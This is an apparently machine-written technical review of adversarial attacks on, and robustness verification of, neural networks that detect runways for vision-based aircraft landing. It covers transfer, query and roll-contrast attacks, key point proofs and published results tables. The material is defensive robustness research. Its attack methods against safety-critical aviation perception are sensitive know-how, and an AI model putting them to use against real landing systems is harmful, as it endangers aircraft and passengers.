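Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, verified a prototype that Boeing developed for landing. It is a U-Net with 75 layers and about two million weights. A U-Net is a segmentation network that shrinks the image's features and then enlarges them, with direct connections between the two halves. The prototype takes greyscale images of 112×112 pixels, shrunk from 4000×3096, and outputs 16 heatmaps: four for the runway's corners, four for the threshold marking and eight for the touchdown markings.

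None of the 16 points may move at all. For each point, the verifier must prove that the original position outscores the other 12,543 positions in the heatmap under every allowed change. Kouvaros and colleagues extended Venus, the verification program that IoUCert also uses, to handle the U-Net's layers and connections. They chose 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each proof. They do not say whether the images were real or rendered.

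The table shows the number of images with each verdict. The conversion to grey levels assumes that pixel values range from 0 to 1 and that "contrast" means multiplying by 1 plus or minus the given size.

| Change | Size | In grey levels | Robust | Not robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 0.013 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
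| Contrast | 0.0005 | up to 0.13 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | up to 1.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | up to 13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 0.00000000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The proofs for noise have almost no practical value. In the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value above 0.25 gives a sum that rounds back to the original value. The failures are more informative, because they show that noise of a quarter of a grey level can move a point on at least eight of the 20 images.

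Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to cause pose errors in service. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because ordinary noise is rarely as harmful as the worst case. The verification results also don't show how far the points moved. If two neighbouring positions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the image fails even though the point moved by only one pixel. That shift is not negligible, however, because one pixel covers about 36 columns and 28 rows of the original camera image.

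They also tried noise only in small areas around the points. The network was robust to noise of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, on every image when the areas were size 2 and on none when they were size 64. When noise covers the whole picture, a tenth of that amount (0.001) breaks at least eight images. Small effects from many pixels seem to add up, as they do in attacks on box detectors.

### Checking the corners together

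A landing system can tolerate some movement of the corners if the pose stays accurate enough. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) use a linear approximation to convert limits on the pose error into a joint limit on all the points. They then bound every heatmap score and search for a combination of scores within those bounds that would put the points outside the limit. If no such combination exists, the network is robust; otherwise the result is undecided.

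Luo and Liu compare this with the earlier method in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), which checks each point separately. The limit on each point has to be strict, because the pose must stay acceptable even if every point moves in the worst way at once. Verifiers that treat the edges of a box as independent lose precision for the same reason.

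The test images show a parked aeroplane with 23 marked points, not a runway. Luo and Liu pasted people and vehicles into the background and tried to verify the network on every blend of the original and altered images. The table gives the share of images verified with one altered image, and the share on which 100 random blends caused no failure.

| Allowed pose error | Joint check | Separate checks | Random tests |
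|---|---|---|---|
| 10° in each angle; 4, 4 and 20 metres | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| half of that | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| a fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| a tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

The joint check is clearly better, and it would suit runway corners because it accounts for corners that move together. But it leaves most images undecided at the strictest limit, which is still 2 metres in one direction. The blends are also a much easier case than an adversarial perturbation, because once the altered image is fixed, a single number describes each blend.

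### Comparing the two stages

Cohen and colleagues combined their results for the box network with those for Boeing's corner network. Both stages have to work, so they took the smaller of the two tolerances for the whole chain. The table gives the largest change at which roughly the stated share of images was still certified for each stage.

| Change | Share certified | Box stage | Corner stage |
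|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 |
| Brightness | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Brightness | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Contrast | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 |

For noise, full certification of the chain therefore stops at 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times smaller than the box stage's own limit of 0.0002. Most of this gap could be an artefact of the levels tested. Kouvaros and colleagues tried nothing between 0.00000001 and 0.001, so the corner network's actual limit could be anywhere in that range, and might even be higher than the box stage's. The brightness result is firmer, because two images failed in the corner stage at 0.0005, while the box stage was still fully certified at 0.002. If certifying 80% of images is enough, the box stage becomes the weaker one.

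The corner requirement is also much stricter. The box may move until its IoU falls to 0.5, but the 16 points may not move by even a single pixel. A corner network held to a looser standard would probably look much more robust. The box tests used 256×256 colour images of one airport, while the corner tests used 112×112 greyscale images. Venus, the verifier used for the corners, can divide a hard problem into smaller ones, but the method used for the boxes cannot. At a noise level of 0.001, neither stage has any certified images. The box result means only that the proofs failed, while the corner result includes eight definite failures.

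Even under identical conditions, the smaller tolerance would not be proven for the chain. If a perturbation moves the predicted box by one pixel, the crop for the corner network moves too, and pixels along the runway's edge can change by many grey levels, which a proof for tiny noise on a fixed crop doesn't cover. The shares don't carry over either, because if each stage fails on 10% of the images, the chain could fail on up to 20%. Cohen and colleagues themselves call the combination naive.

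SAIL's *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an account by the Imperial College group behind the corner proofs, lists requirements for the whole system as future work. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined a whole landing system that uses a U-Net to detect the runway points. They used sampling because they considered the system's vision software far beyond the reach of verification tools. They learned a bound on the pose error under different lighting from about 40,000 simulated images, then used it to work out where the aircraft could fly. The bound held for 92.4% of the samples. All 30 test landings in the lighting conditions they judged safe met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions violated it. These results are useful evidence about sun glare, but an adversarial perturbation could easily cause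 an error outside the bound.

### Attacking and scoring runway masks

Nobody appears to have published a gradient attack on a runway segmentation network trained on BARS, the Runway Landing Dataset or other X-Plane images. Published attacks on a corner detector based on YOLOv8-Pose do not use its gradients. Bougacha and colleagues note that work on the two segmentation datasets has focused on mask and boundary quality. The closest evidence on how attacks would affect runway masks comes from general segmentation networks.

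In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked two common networks, DeepLabv3 and PSPNet, with a budget of 8 grey levels. On Pascal VOC, 20 steps of PGD reduced DeepLabv3's mean IoU from 76.2% to 5.5% and PSPNet's from 72.8% to 6.2%. IoU for masks compares sets of pixels instead of boxes, and mean IoU is the average over classes.

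Their own attack, EroSeg, was stronger than PGD. It starts with pixels that the network classifies correctly but with a confidence below 0.8, then raises this threshold at each step *t*:

τₜ = 1 − 0.2 · *e*^(−0.8*t*)

The threshold is 0.91 after one step and 0.96 after two. Pixels near an object's boundary tend to have low confidence, so the attack would probably erode the runway's edges first and then spread inward. Even a partly successful attack could therefore move the corners.

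EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. This weighting is far too weak for a runway that fills 0.11% of the image, which would still have only about 0.27% of the total weight. An attack meant to erase the runway should use the loss on runway pixels alone, and one meant to create a false runway should use the loss on a chosen patch of background.

Surviving a single attack is not enough to show that a network is robust. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image, also with a budget of 8 grey levels, and kept the worst result. Several of the attacks used 200 or 300 steps. Networks trained on half clean and half attacked images, which earlier work had reported as robust, lost practically all their accuracy. One such DeepLabv3 fell to a mean IoU of 0.01% on Pascal VOC.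 Song and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3 with the same kind of attack and measured 24.6% after 20 steps of PGD. The two networks are not identical, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference. But Song and colleagues' scores were still falling steeply between 10 and 20 steps, which suggests a longer attack would have lowered them further.

A network's measured robustness depends on the metric as well as the attack. One PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained only on attacked images still classified 46.2% of all pixels correctly under the worst attack. Its accuracy was only 9.1% when they ignored the background, and its mean IoU was 5.9%. Runway images have far more background than most of the photographs in that test, so overall accuracy would understate an attack's effect even more.

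Mean IoU can also mislead if the evaluator pools the pixels of all images. Suppose a network perfectly segments a nearby runway of 240,000 pixels in one image and completely misses a distant runway of 1,200 pixels in another. The pooled IoU for the runway class is 99.5%, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues recommend reporting this image-wise average as well.

For landing, a test should also measure how far an attack moves the corners or centreline. Carnegie Mellon University's *Methods and Results*, a student project page, describes fitting a centreline to masks predicted on images from BARS and the Runway Landing Dataset. On clean images, the median sideways error was about two pixels, and most of the large errors came from masks with an IoU below 0.7. An IoU of 0.7 is therefore a more sensible pass mark for an attacked mask than the 0.5 usually used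 for boxes. Neither dataset records the aircraft's pose, so a test on them could measure errors in pixels but not in metres. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote a plugin for X-Plane 12 that records the pose during automated landings, and used 250 descents in its first experiments. A test that attacked a segmentation network on images from those descents could measure the position error directly.

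## Attacks that do not use the network's gradients

Someone without a runway detector's weights can attack it by computing a perturbation on a substitute network (a transfer attack) or by testing many altered images on the detector itself (a query attack).

Nobody appears to have published either kind of pixel attack on a runway detector. Lébé and colleagues used only white-box attacks, and Li and colleagues do not say which network supplied the gradients for their seven attacks, so neither study can serve as a transfer test. The available evidence comes from detectors of other objects and from one runway study that searches over camera roll and contrast instead of individual pixels.

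### Transfer from a substitute

An attacker can use several substitutes at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them may exploit a weakness that many detectors share. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the attacker in effect looks for the δ that maximises

Σ α*ₘ* L(D*ₘ*(*x* + δ), *y*)

where D*ₘ* is one of the substitutes and the positive weights α*ₘ* add up to 1. Xie and colleagues tried something simpler in 2017. They added up perturbations computed on several known networks, which lowered the score of a detector they had not used from 80.20% to 64.52%. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the near-total collapse their white-box attacks caused.

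Substitute models for runway detectors used to be hard to get, because most earlier papers on vision-based landing came without weights or code. Bougacha and colleagues have since published LARD v2 together with two YOLOv8 and eleven YOLOv11 models, so an attacker doesn't have to train a substitute. A commercial system would probably differ from these models in architecture, training images and input size all at once. Nguyen and colleagues treat each difference as a separate test of transfer.

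Transfer tests would be easy to run on the thirteen models. The eleven YOLOv11 models share an architecture and training settings and differ only in the image sources they were trained on. Computing perturbations on one and applying them to the other ten would show how much transfer depends on the training images. Applying perturbations computed on SSD to LipSSD would also provide one of the missing checks on whether LipSSD's gradients are useless to an attacker.

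Patch attacks suggest that the substitute's architecture strongly affects how well an attack transfers. A patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the image and can change the pixels there by any amount. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors. One computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches computed on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them. Patches computed on a transformer-based detector succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches computed on YOLO models succeeded between 16.19% and 61.90% of the time against the transformer-based detector.

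*针对低空安防智能目标检测技术的对抗攻击方法研究*, a Chinese study of attacks on aircraft detection, found average success rates above 65% when patches were transferred between different sizes of YOLOv8. Bougacha and colleagues' models would therefore be sensible substitutes for attacking another YOLO. But small perturbations would probably succeed less often, because they are much more constrained than patches.

### Searching by queries

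A query attack has to find out by trial what a gradient would reveal at once. One way is to pick a random pattern *u*, add a little of it to the image, subtract the same amount, and compare the two confidence scores *s*:

slope along *u* ≈ [*s*(*x* + *hu*) − *s*(*x* − *hu*)] / 2*h*

Here *h* is a small step. The calculation takes two queries and measures the slope in only one direction. A white-box attacker gets the slope for all three million values of a 1024×1024 colour image from one gradient computation. Measuring these slopes individually would take at least one query each, or about six days at the six images per second of Daedalean's camera. Practical query attacks therefore change many pixels together. The widely used Square Attack changes random square areas of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

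The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the detector returns. An attacker who wants to hide a runway can watch its confidence score fall, for example from 0.9 to 0.8, until the box disappears. An attacker who wants to create a false runway may have no score to follow until a false box crosses the confidence threshold, because the detector does not report candidates below it.

Nguyen and colleagues limit attacks to ten queries. They consider it impractical to use 5,000 to 100,000, as several earlier studies did, because a defender could easily notice so many. That many queries would also take too long in flight. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the whole distance range of LARD v2 in about 80 seconds, and in that time Daedalean's camera would take about 490 images, all different. The attacker would therefore need a copy of the system on the ground to search for one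 pattern that works on images the camera has not yet taken.

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) compares transfer and query attacks on general detectors. Transfer attacks were usually much faster, and query attacks left more visible changes. Transfer attacks look like the more realistic threat to a proprietary runway detector, if they work at all with small perturbations.

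### What survives the transfer

The best general evidence on that question is an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They used an attack called EBAD to compute perturbations on each of seven detectors, then applied them to all seven, which gives 49 pairs. They used 500 random images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 grey levels. In a separate test, they added random noise with the same limit to all 5,000 images of the same COCO set.

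The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that each detector lost. The black-box column is the average loss across attacks that used each of the other six detectors as the substitute.

| Detector | White-box | Black-box | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| RetinaNet | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet backbone | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| FCOS | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
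| Faster R-CNN | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| GLIP | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 to 4.1 |
| DETR | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone had the largest white-box loss, 43.38%, and the smallest black-box loss, 4.41%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that white-box and black-box robustness are not correlated. Seven detectors are too few to establish that in general, and RetinaNet did badly on both. But the YOLOv3 result shows that a white-box ranking can be reversed when the attacker has only a substitute model. Lébé and colleagues' ranking of SSD, FCOS and their constrained versions might also change under such an attack.

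Random noise did more than half as much damage as the transferred perturbations for every detector in the table, so much of the black-box loss may not be due to transfer. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) avoids this confusion in tests of printed patches by comparing each patch with a control object of the same size. For the same reason, a transfer test on runway detectors should include a random perturbation of the same size as the transferred one.

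EBAD is also an odd choice for predicting how attacks would affect runway detectors. It tries to change an object's class, so, like TOG's mislabelling attack, it doesn't apply to runways. Its white-box results are weak. With ten steps on all 5,000 images, it lowered the Darknet YOLOv3's mAP by 21.97%, while an untargeted TOG attack lowered it by 60.22%. Some transferred perturbations did more damage than white-box ones. For example, DETR's mAP fell by 8.01% with perturbations made on DETR itself and by 8.81% with those from RetinaNet.

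Using more substitute detectors made the attack stronger. Perturbations computed on two substitutes lowered the mAP of DETR, which was not one of them, by 16.61%, and adding two more substitutes increased the drop to 25.47%. Newer detectors lost less mAP. The most robust version of Grounding DINO, which also learns from text, lost 6.06% when the attack used all four substitutes.

All these perturbations are far larger than the ones that worked against SSD on runways. A change of 10 grey levels in every value of a 1024×1024 image has an ℓ2 size of about 70, compared with Lébé and colleagues' budget of 1.0. If 10 grey levels do so little after transfer, an attack at the runway budget might do almost nothing. But runway detectors are trained on only one kind of object, in fairly uniform public images, so two of them may share more weaknesses than two detectors of everyday objects. Only a test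 on runways can show whether attacks at this budget transfer.

### A search over roll and contrast

In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus published a gradient-free attack on runway images. The only changes it makes are rotating the image, as if the aircraft had rolled, and adjusting its contrast. It searches for the combination of the two that produces the largest position error.

They trained YOLOv8-Pose, a version of YOLOv8 that outputs a runway's four corners as well as its box, on LARD v2. A conventional solver then computes the aircraft's position from the corners of the most confident detection. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction moves the corners in the image but does not move the aircraft, so the computed position should stay the same. The position error for a roll φ and contrast factor α is

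E(φ, α) = ‖*p̂*(φ, α) − *p*‖₂

where *p̂* is the computed position and *p* the true one. An image survives if no roll and contrast found within the allowed range pushes this error above 1,000 metres. If the detector loses the runway, Theau and Ducoffe set the error to 5,000 metres.

They compared three searches on 100 random images: APGD, random sampling, and GeoRobust, a tool that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It follows the gradient of the position error with respect to roll and contrast, so they replaced the usual position solver with one that passes gradients through.

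GeoRobust builds on an older method called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". It tests the centre of the search range, divides the range into thirds and tests the centre of each new piece. If the error can't change faster than some rate K, the largest error in a piece with centre *c* and half-length σ is at most

E(*c*) + Kσ

K is unknown, so DIRECT divides every piece that would have the highest bound for at least one value of K. A small K favours pieces whose centres already have large errors, and a large K favours big pieces that the search has barely explored.

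Suppose the allowed roll is from −15° to 15°, and the errors at −10°, 0° and 10° are 300, 200 and 900 metres. The three pieces are equally long, so the one around 10° has the highest bound for any K. DIRECT divides that piece next, testing 6.7° and 13.3°. Once the pieces around 10° are small, a large K makes the two undivided pieces candidates again, and the search returns to them.

GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll, from ±2° to ±30°. APGD did no better than random sampling when only roll could change, and did worse when contrast could change too. With roll limited to ±10° and the contrast factor between 0.7 and 1.4, APGD's median error levelled off at about 500 metres. GeoRobust's median error passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, so at least half of the images had failed. With ±30° of roll and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5, the survival rate was almost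 zero. Theau and Ducoffe plot the other survival rates but do not give the values.

Theau and Ducoffe also measured a critical roll, the smallest range of roll angles at which fewer than 10% of images survive. With GeoRobust, it was about 15° for images taken less than 2,600 metres from the runway and about 30° for those taken from further away. With APGD, at least 10% of images still survived at the test's limit of 45° in most cases. They describe 45° as the boundary of guaranteed robustness, but their own results contradict this, since GeoRobust broke nearly all the images at much smaller angles.

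### What the search discarded

Within ten iterations, GeoRobust narrowed its search to less than 20% of the original range. Theau and Ducoffe say it discarded "mathematically safe regions", which could save a formal verifier most of its work.

GeoRobust does not prove that the regions it sets aside are safe. The 20% is the total size of the pieces it currently ranks as most promising, and according to Wang and colleagues, these are only more likely than the others to contain the worst case. A verifier that skipped the other 80% could therefore miss a failure. In the example, plain DIRECT sets aside two thirds of the range after testing three angles, but the worst error could still be at −14°. The search is certain to find the worst case eventually because it keeps dividing every piece, including those it has set aside.

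This eventual certainty requires the error to change at a limited rate. Theau and Ducoffe's argument that it does assumes that the same detection remains top-ranked and that the corners never form a degenerate shape. When the detector loses the runway, the error jumps to 5,000 metres and that condition fails. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the system fails completely, although the search can still find such failures in practice.

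With so few parameters, a grid search, which is much simpler, might work as well as GeoRobust. Testing every tenth of a degree from −15° to 15° takes 301 images. Wang and colleagues note that, in the worst case, GeoRobust needs as many queries as a grid search. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested classifiers on a grid of 775 rotations and shifts per image, and a finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly further. Theau and Ducoffe did not compare GeoRobust with a grid search.

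### Why gradients work for pixels and fail for roll

Gradient search can handle three million pixel values but not a single angle. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result for classifiers. Its plots of the loss against rotation and shift show many separate peaks of different heights, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. Mądry and colleagues' restarts of PGD suggest that the peaks over pixels are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches.

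A search over a single angle can get stuck partly because it can only increase or decrease the angle, and it stops as soon as both changes lower the error. A search over three million pixel values nearly always has some direction left that raises the loss.

The size of the gain differs as well. The slope of the loss with respect to roll is

dL/dφ = Σ (∂L/∂*x*ⱼ) · (∂*x*ⱼ/∂φ)

where *x*ⱼ is one pixel value. A pixel attacker chooses the sign of every change so that all the terms add up. A roll fixes how each pixel changes, so the terms mostly cancel. If they cancelled as thoroughly as random noise does, the total for a 1024×1024 colour image would be about 1,800 times smaller than the pixel attacker's. What remains is a weak slope that can reverse after a fraction of a degree.

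A 15° roll also moves a corner that is 200 pixels from the centre by 52 pixels. This step is so large that the gradient at 0° contains almost no information about what happens at 15°. Once the detector loses the runway, the error is a constant 5,000 metres, so its gradient is zero.

Random sampling works on angles because harmful ones can be common, though it is nearly useless against pixels. If 10% of the allowed angles cause a failure, the chance that 50 random tries all miss them is about 1 in 200. Engstrom and colleagues lowered a classifier's accuracy on small photographs from 93% to 3% with a grid search over rotations and shifts.

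Theau and Ducoffe rule out the replacement solver as another explanation for APGD's poor results. Given the network's predicted corners for 1,000 unaltered images, the usual solver had a median error of 201.3 metres and the replacement 238.0 metres. The medians are similar, but the replacement's average error was 58.6% of the distance, so it was badly wrong on some images. It probably made the attack harder for APGD on those images, although Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that gradient search would have done poorly anyway.

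### How serious the failures are

The median error on unaltered images was about 200 metres, which is already too large for landing. Even with the true corners, it was about 70 metres, so the network is not the only source of error. A better system than the one GeoRobust tests might tolerate more roll.

The 1,000-metre threshold is very loose. LARD v2 includes images taken 280 metres before the runway, where the computed position could be off by three times the remaining distance and the image would still count as a survivor. A threshold of 100 metres would be more meaningful, but most images would fail it even without rotation.

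Lost runways bias the results in the other direction, because they always count as failures even though a landing system would detect that it had no position and could hand over to the pilot. A position reported with confidence but 1,200 metres off is more dangerous. Theau and Ducoffe do not report how many failures were of each kind.

The critical roll is also a poor guide to when failures begin, because over 90% of the images have failed by then. Each distance group has only about 25 images, so at most two have not failed at the critical roll. The smallest roll at which any image fails would be more useful to a developer. Theau and Ducoffe say that a landing system must withstand rolls of up to 5°, which occur in light turbulence, and that commercial airliners rarely exceed 30°.

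Some of the failures may only reflect the limits of the training data. Bougacha and colleagues' rules for LARD v2 allow rolls of up to 10° within 2,500 metres of the runway, 15° from there to 4,500 metres, and 30° further out. Theau and Ducoffe add their rotation to the roll an image already has, so a nearby image with 10° of roll can end up at 25°, well outside the dataset's definition of a normal approach at that distance. This could be one reason detection fails at smaller angles in nearby images than in distant ones. Rotation also leaves empty corners in the image, which Theau and Ducoffe fill with mirrored scenery that no real camera would record.

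### Plausible changes or pixel noise

Theau and Ducoffe argue that safety-critical systems need testing against physically plausible disturbances rather than "abstract pixel-wise noise". Aircraft roll and changes in lighting occur on every flight, unlike perturbations tuned to a network's weights. They left Square Attack out of their comparison because altering patches of the image doesn't resemble camera motion.

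Nguyen and colleagues call attacks based on rotation and lighting underexplored for object detection, so their choice also fills a gap. Proofs of robustness to geometric changes are scarce because they are difficult. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes this robustness as intrinsically much harder to verify than robustness to pixel noise, because pixel values change very nonlinearly as an image rotates.

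Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to rotations and shifts is largely independent of robustness to pixel perturbations, and that combining the two kinds of change lowers accuracy further than either does alone. A detector that passes every test of roll and contrast could therefore still fail after a tiny change to the pixels of an image.

Roll and contrast are also only two parameters, and they don't describe compression errors, a failing sensor, a dirty lens or anything else that a tester didn't think to include. A pixel budget at least covers any of these changes that are small enough to fit within it. An attacker who has tampered with the image feed also isn't limited to plausible changes, and a fake roll would be a poor choice because the aircraft's inertial sensors would show that it was still level.

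Theau and Ducoffe have the stronger case for ordinary flights, where a failure at 5° of roll would matter more than one caused by a pattern that only an attacker could produce. A developer with limited time should look for the roll failure first. But Theau and Ducoffe's results cannot replace a pixel test for digital attacks. Their code is public, so someone could add small pixel perturbations to images already rolled by 5° and measure how far the computed position moves.

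## How image source, runway size and distance affect fragility

An attack can severely degrade a detector on one set of images and do much less damage on another, even with the same architecture and attack budget. Several properties of runway images might make attacks easier. The most obvious is the runway's small size in the image, because the same error in position matters more when the bounding box is small.

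Suppose a perturbation can move each edge of a perfect box by 1 pixel. The worst case is that all four edges move inward. A 40×20 box then shrinks to 38×18 pixels and keeps an IoU of about 0.86, while a 10×5 box shrinks to 8×3 and falls to 0.48, below the usual threshold of 0.5. For a box *w* pixels wide and *h* high whose edges all move inward by *d*,

IoU = (1 − 2*d*/*w*)(1 − 2*d*/*h*)

Halving both sides of a box therefore halves the movement it can tolerate.

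### What distance does to a runway

LARD v2's camera has a 60° field of view across 1024 pixels, so something *W* metres wide at a distance of *D* metres appears about 887*W*/*D* pixels wide. The table applies this to a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from its centreline on a 3° approach with level wings. The bounding box is usually larger when the aircraft is banked or off to one side.

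| Distance to the runway | Box, in pixels | Inward movement of each edge that lowers IoU to 0.5, in pixels | Change to every runway value that uses up an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 7×16 | 1.3 | 15.5 |
| 2,500 m | 16×28 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 m | 40×45 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 280 m | 143×89 | 15.9 | 1.8 |

Bougacha and colleagues drew ten camera poses per runway from each of three distance ranges, with boundaries at 2,500 and 4,500 metres. Before they discarded any images, two thirds of the poses were more than 2,500 metres from the runway, where each edge of the example box can move by less than 3 pixels. Real predicted boxes can move even less, because they are imperfect before any attack. For example, the YOLOv8 that scored 96.7% at an IoU of 0.5 scored only 81.2% at 0.75.

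The last column shows a second disadvantage of distance. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate it on the runway, and a small runway has fewer values to change. At 6,000 metres, a budget of 1.0 can change every runway value by about 15 grey levels. If the runway differs from the grass by less than that, the attacker can make the two match. No detector could then find the runway, so the failure would not be evidence of a weakness in the network. This is probably rare, though. LipFCOS, the Lipschitz-constrained version of FCOS, kept an mAP@50 of 82.4% under the vanishing attack at this budget, so either most runways have more contrast or the attack missed an easy solution.

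Cohen and colleagues saw an effect of distance in their proofs for the four-coordinate network. They followed one approach to the runway and allowed a brightness change of 0.002, or half a grey level. When the aircraft was far away, the lowest IoU they could guarantee dropped to 0.34. (They also list 0.002 as a level at which every test image passed, so the approach probably included images from outside the test set.)

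Geometry alone may explain why the network fails first on distant runways. In Cohen and colleagues' test images, the largest true box had about ten times the area of the smallest. If two such boxes have the same shape, the edges of the larger one can move about three times as far for the same drop in IoU. This pattern could therefore appear even if the network were equally sensitive at every distance. Edge movement at each distance would show whether the network is also more sensitive at long range, but Cohen and colleagues do not report it. They also leave open how far from the runway a detector should have to be stable, and at what IoU.

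The geometric argument is weaker for SSD, which predicts shifts as fractions of an anchor's size. The same output error therefore moves a small box by fewer pixels than a large one, and the IoU falls by about the same amount for both. If small runways are easier to attack in SSD, the cause is more likely the concentrated budget or the small number of pixels that show the runway.

In Theau and Ducoffe's search over camera roll, the detector failed at smaller angles on nearby runways than on distant ones, though the training data may be the reason. Greater distance therefore doesn't make a detector more fragile to every kind of change.

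### Small objects in other attack tests

Halmosi and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation networks often erase small objects while large ones survive. One network, trained only on attacked images, had a mean IoU on clean images of 72.1% when they pooled the pixels of all images and 74.1% when they averaged over images. Under attack, the pooled score fell to 32.8% and the average to 13.2%. Large objects dominate the pooled score, so its smaller drop suggests that training made the network more robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted masks support this. In one example, the attack deleted several small birds completely but left much of a large one.

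This attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels per pixel, so the attacker could not change a small bird's pixels more by changing others less. Small objects must have been vulnerable for another reason, perhaps because the network relies more on their surroundings, which the attacker also controls. A larger network trained by the same method showed the same bias, but networks trained only on attacked images by two other methods did not, scoring higher on the image-wise average than on the pooled score.

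Nguyen and colleagues list the lack of defences designed for small objects as one of the gaps in research on box detectors. They tested attacks on COCO, which counts an object as small if it covers less than 32×32 pixels. By that definition, the runway in the table is small until the aircraft is about 1.5 kilometres away.

### Runways and road users at the same budget

Lébé and colleagues made the most direct comparison between runways and other objects by running their white-box attacks on both LARD v2 and KITTI, a dataset of driving images with cars, cyclists and pedestrians as its three object classes. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the attack on the classification loss lowered SSD's mAP@50 from 79.8% to 22.9% on KITTI and from 95.1% to 2.6% on LARD v2.

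Because the clean scores differ, the table gives the percentage of its clean score that each detector kept under each attack.

| Detector | Images | Clean mAP@50 | Classification loss | Box position | Fabrication | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | KITTI | 79.8 | 29 | 34 | 26 | 41 |
| SSD | LARD | 95.1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| LipSSD | KITTI | 76.8 | 85 | 92 | 96 | 99 |
| LipSSD | LARD | 94.8 | 24 | 21 | 48 | 50 |
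| FCOS | KITTI | 78.7 | 45 | 47 | 56 | 73 |
| FCOS | LARD | 96.5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| LipFCOS | KITTI | 74.7 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| LipFCOS | LARD | 88.8 | 76 | 42 | 99 | 93 |

The detectors kept a smaller share of their score on runways than on the other dataset in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was LipFCOS under fabrication, where both values were close to 100%. A difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two datasets differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify.

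Resolution does not explain the difference between the two sets, because Lébé and colleagues resized the images in both to 1024×1024 pixels. The attack budget therefore allows the same average change per pixel value in each set.

Having only one class should have made the runway detectors more robust than the KITTI detectors. An attacker can only make the detector mistake a runway for background, while a car in KITTI can also be misclassified as a cyclist. The runway detectors also had more training data, about 57,000 images against 5,000 for KITTI. Lébé and colleagues describe KITTI as the more challenging dataset, and the scores on clean images support this, so a detector can be fragile even when its task is easy on clean images.

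**Object size** is a better candidate. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which proposes a defence against visible patches that hide objects, reports that 44.6% of KITTI objects cover less than 0.6% of the image. At Lébé and colleagues' resolution, more than half would therefore cover at least about 6,300 pixels. The runway in the distance table reaches that size only about 450 metres before the threshold. An attacker who uses the whole budget on an object of 6,300 pixels can change each of its pixel values by about 1.9 grey levels, compared with 8 for the runway at 2,500 metres.

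**The number of objects** probably affects fragility too. LARD images usually contain one runway or a few, while KITTI images contain several objects, and the attacker has one budget for the whole image. If *k* objects each need their own perturbation, an equal split gives each an ℓ2 budget of ε/√*k*. With ε = 1, four cars would get 0.5 each.

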